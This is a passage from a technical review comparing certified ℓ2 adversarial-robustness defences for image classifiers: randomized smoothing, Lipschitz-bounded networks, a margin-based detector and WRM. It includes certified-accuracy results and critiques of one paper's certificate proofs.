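| Adaptive randomized smoothing | 51.4% | 31.8% |
| HyCAS | 56.7% | 36.8% |
| CAT-RS, as measured by Sun and colleagues | 58.8% | 38.5% |

HyCAS improves on the baselines that Dhar and colleagues chose by about 5 points at both radii, but CAT-RS does slightly better with the same ResNet-110 architecture and no Lipschitz constraint. On ImageNet, HyCAS reaches a certified accuracy of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at 1.0, more than plain noise training but far less than diffusion denoising. The largest reported gain in certified accuracy for HyCAS, 7.3 points, is on chest X-rays.

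Results at larger radii are harder to accept. With σ = 0.25, Cohen's certificate cannot exceed about 0.95, yet Dhar and colleagues report 8.5% certified accuracy for HyCAS at a radius of 2.0 on CIFAR-10. Only the second certificate could provide this, and it would need a gap of 8 between the top two scores. They prove that each block is at most 2-Lipschitz and wrongly conclude that a stack of blocks is too. The bound doubles with every block and reaches 1,024 after ten. Their algorithm corrects for this by shrinking the last layer, in this case by a factor of 512. This shrinks the gap by the same factor, so the network would need a gap of about 4,100 before the correction.

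Returning whichever certificate is larger can also make the certified radius wrong. Suppose smoothing gives label A with radius 0.5 and the averaged scores give label B with radius 0.3, so the algorithm returns A with radius 0.5. If an attacker moves the image by 0.4, A's radius may fall to 0.1 while B's rises to 0.7. The algorithm then returns B, even though the image moved by less than the certified 0.5. The combined classifier therefore needs its own proof, even if each certificate is valid for its own classifier.

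### Any network or a fast answer

Smoothing can certify any classifier, including the current best, because Cohen's theorem assumes nothing about the base network. It can therefore certify transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing also has results at larger radii, with several smoothed systems certifying 12% or more of ImageNet images at radius 3.0, while LipNeXt's results stop at 1.0.

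These advantages may not matter for a system that must certify every input in real time. A driving system has tens of milliseconds per camera frame, and Cohen's full certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Smoothing can return a label without a radius much faster, but then the system has no basis for deciding which labels to trust. A Lipschitz network provides the label and radius together.

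The restriction on architecture may also limit these networks less than the accuracy gap suggests. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU units can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is still unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have. If it does, the gap has more to do with training and data than with what these networks can represent.

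Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to avoid both drawbacks by rejecting suspicious images. If a small perturbation has changed an image's label, the image must be close to the decision boundary, so the gap between its top two scores must be small. With a valid Lipschitz constant, rejecting every image whose gap is below a threshold catches all such attacks. An ordinary network has no useful constant, so they estimate one near each image. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every successful attack they tried, and 62% to 82% of those rejections were certified.

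The detector's drawback is that it also rejects clean images. At radius 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of them on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 32.2% after adversarial training. So although the detector doesn't change the network, the network still needs robust training at this radius.

### Where WRM still appears

WRM is missing from these recent comparisons of certified ℓ2 defences. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks. The certified baselines for HyCAS are four smoothing methods and two Lipschitz networks. Zhang and colleagues use five baselines, none of which is WRM. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues sort defences into adversarial training, formal verification, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks. They mention the Wasserstein distance only when discussing generative models.

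These papers probably omit WRM because they rank methods by certified accuracy per image, which the original WRM paper does not report. Its absence is therefore not evidence that it would do badly. Researchers who study Wasserstein robustness still use WRM. The 2025 gradient-flow study ran it as a baseline on MNIST, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built on its penalised search in 2026.
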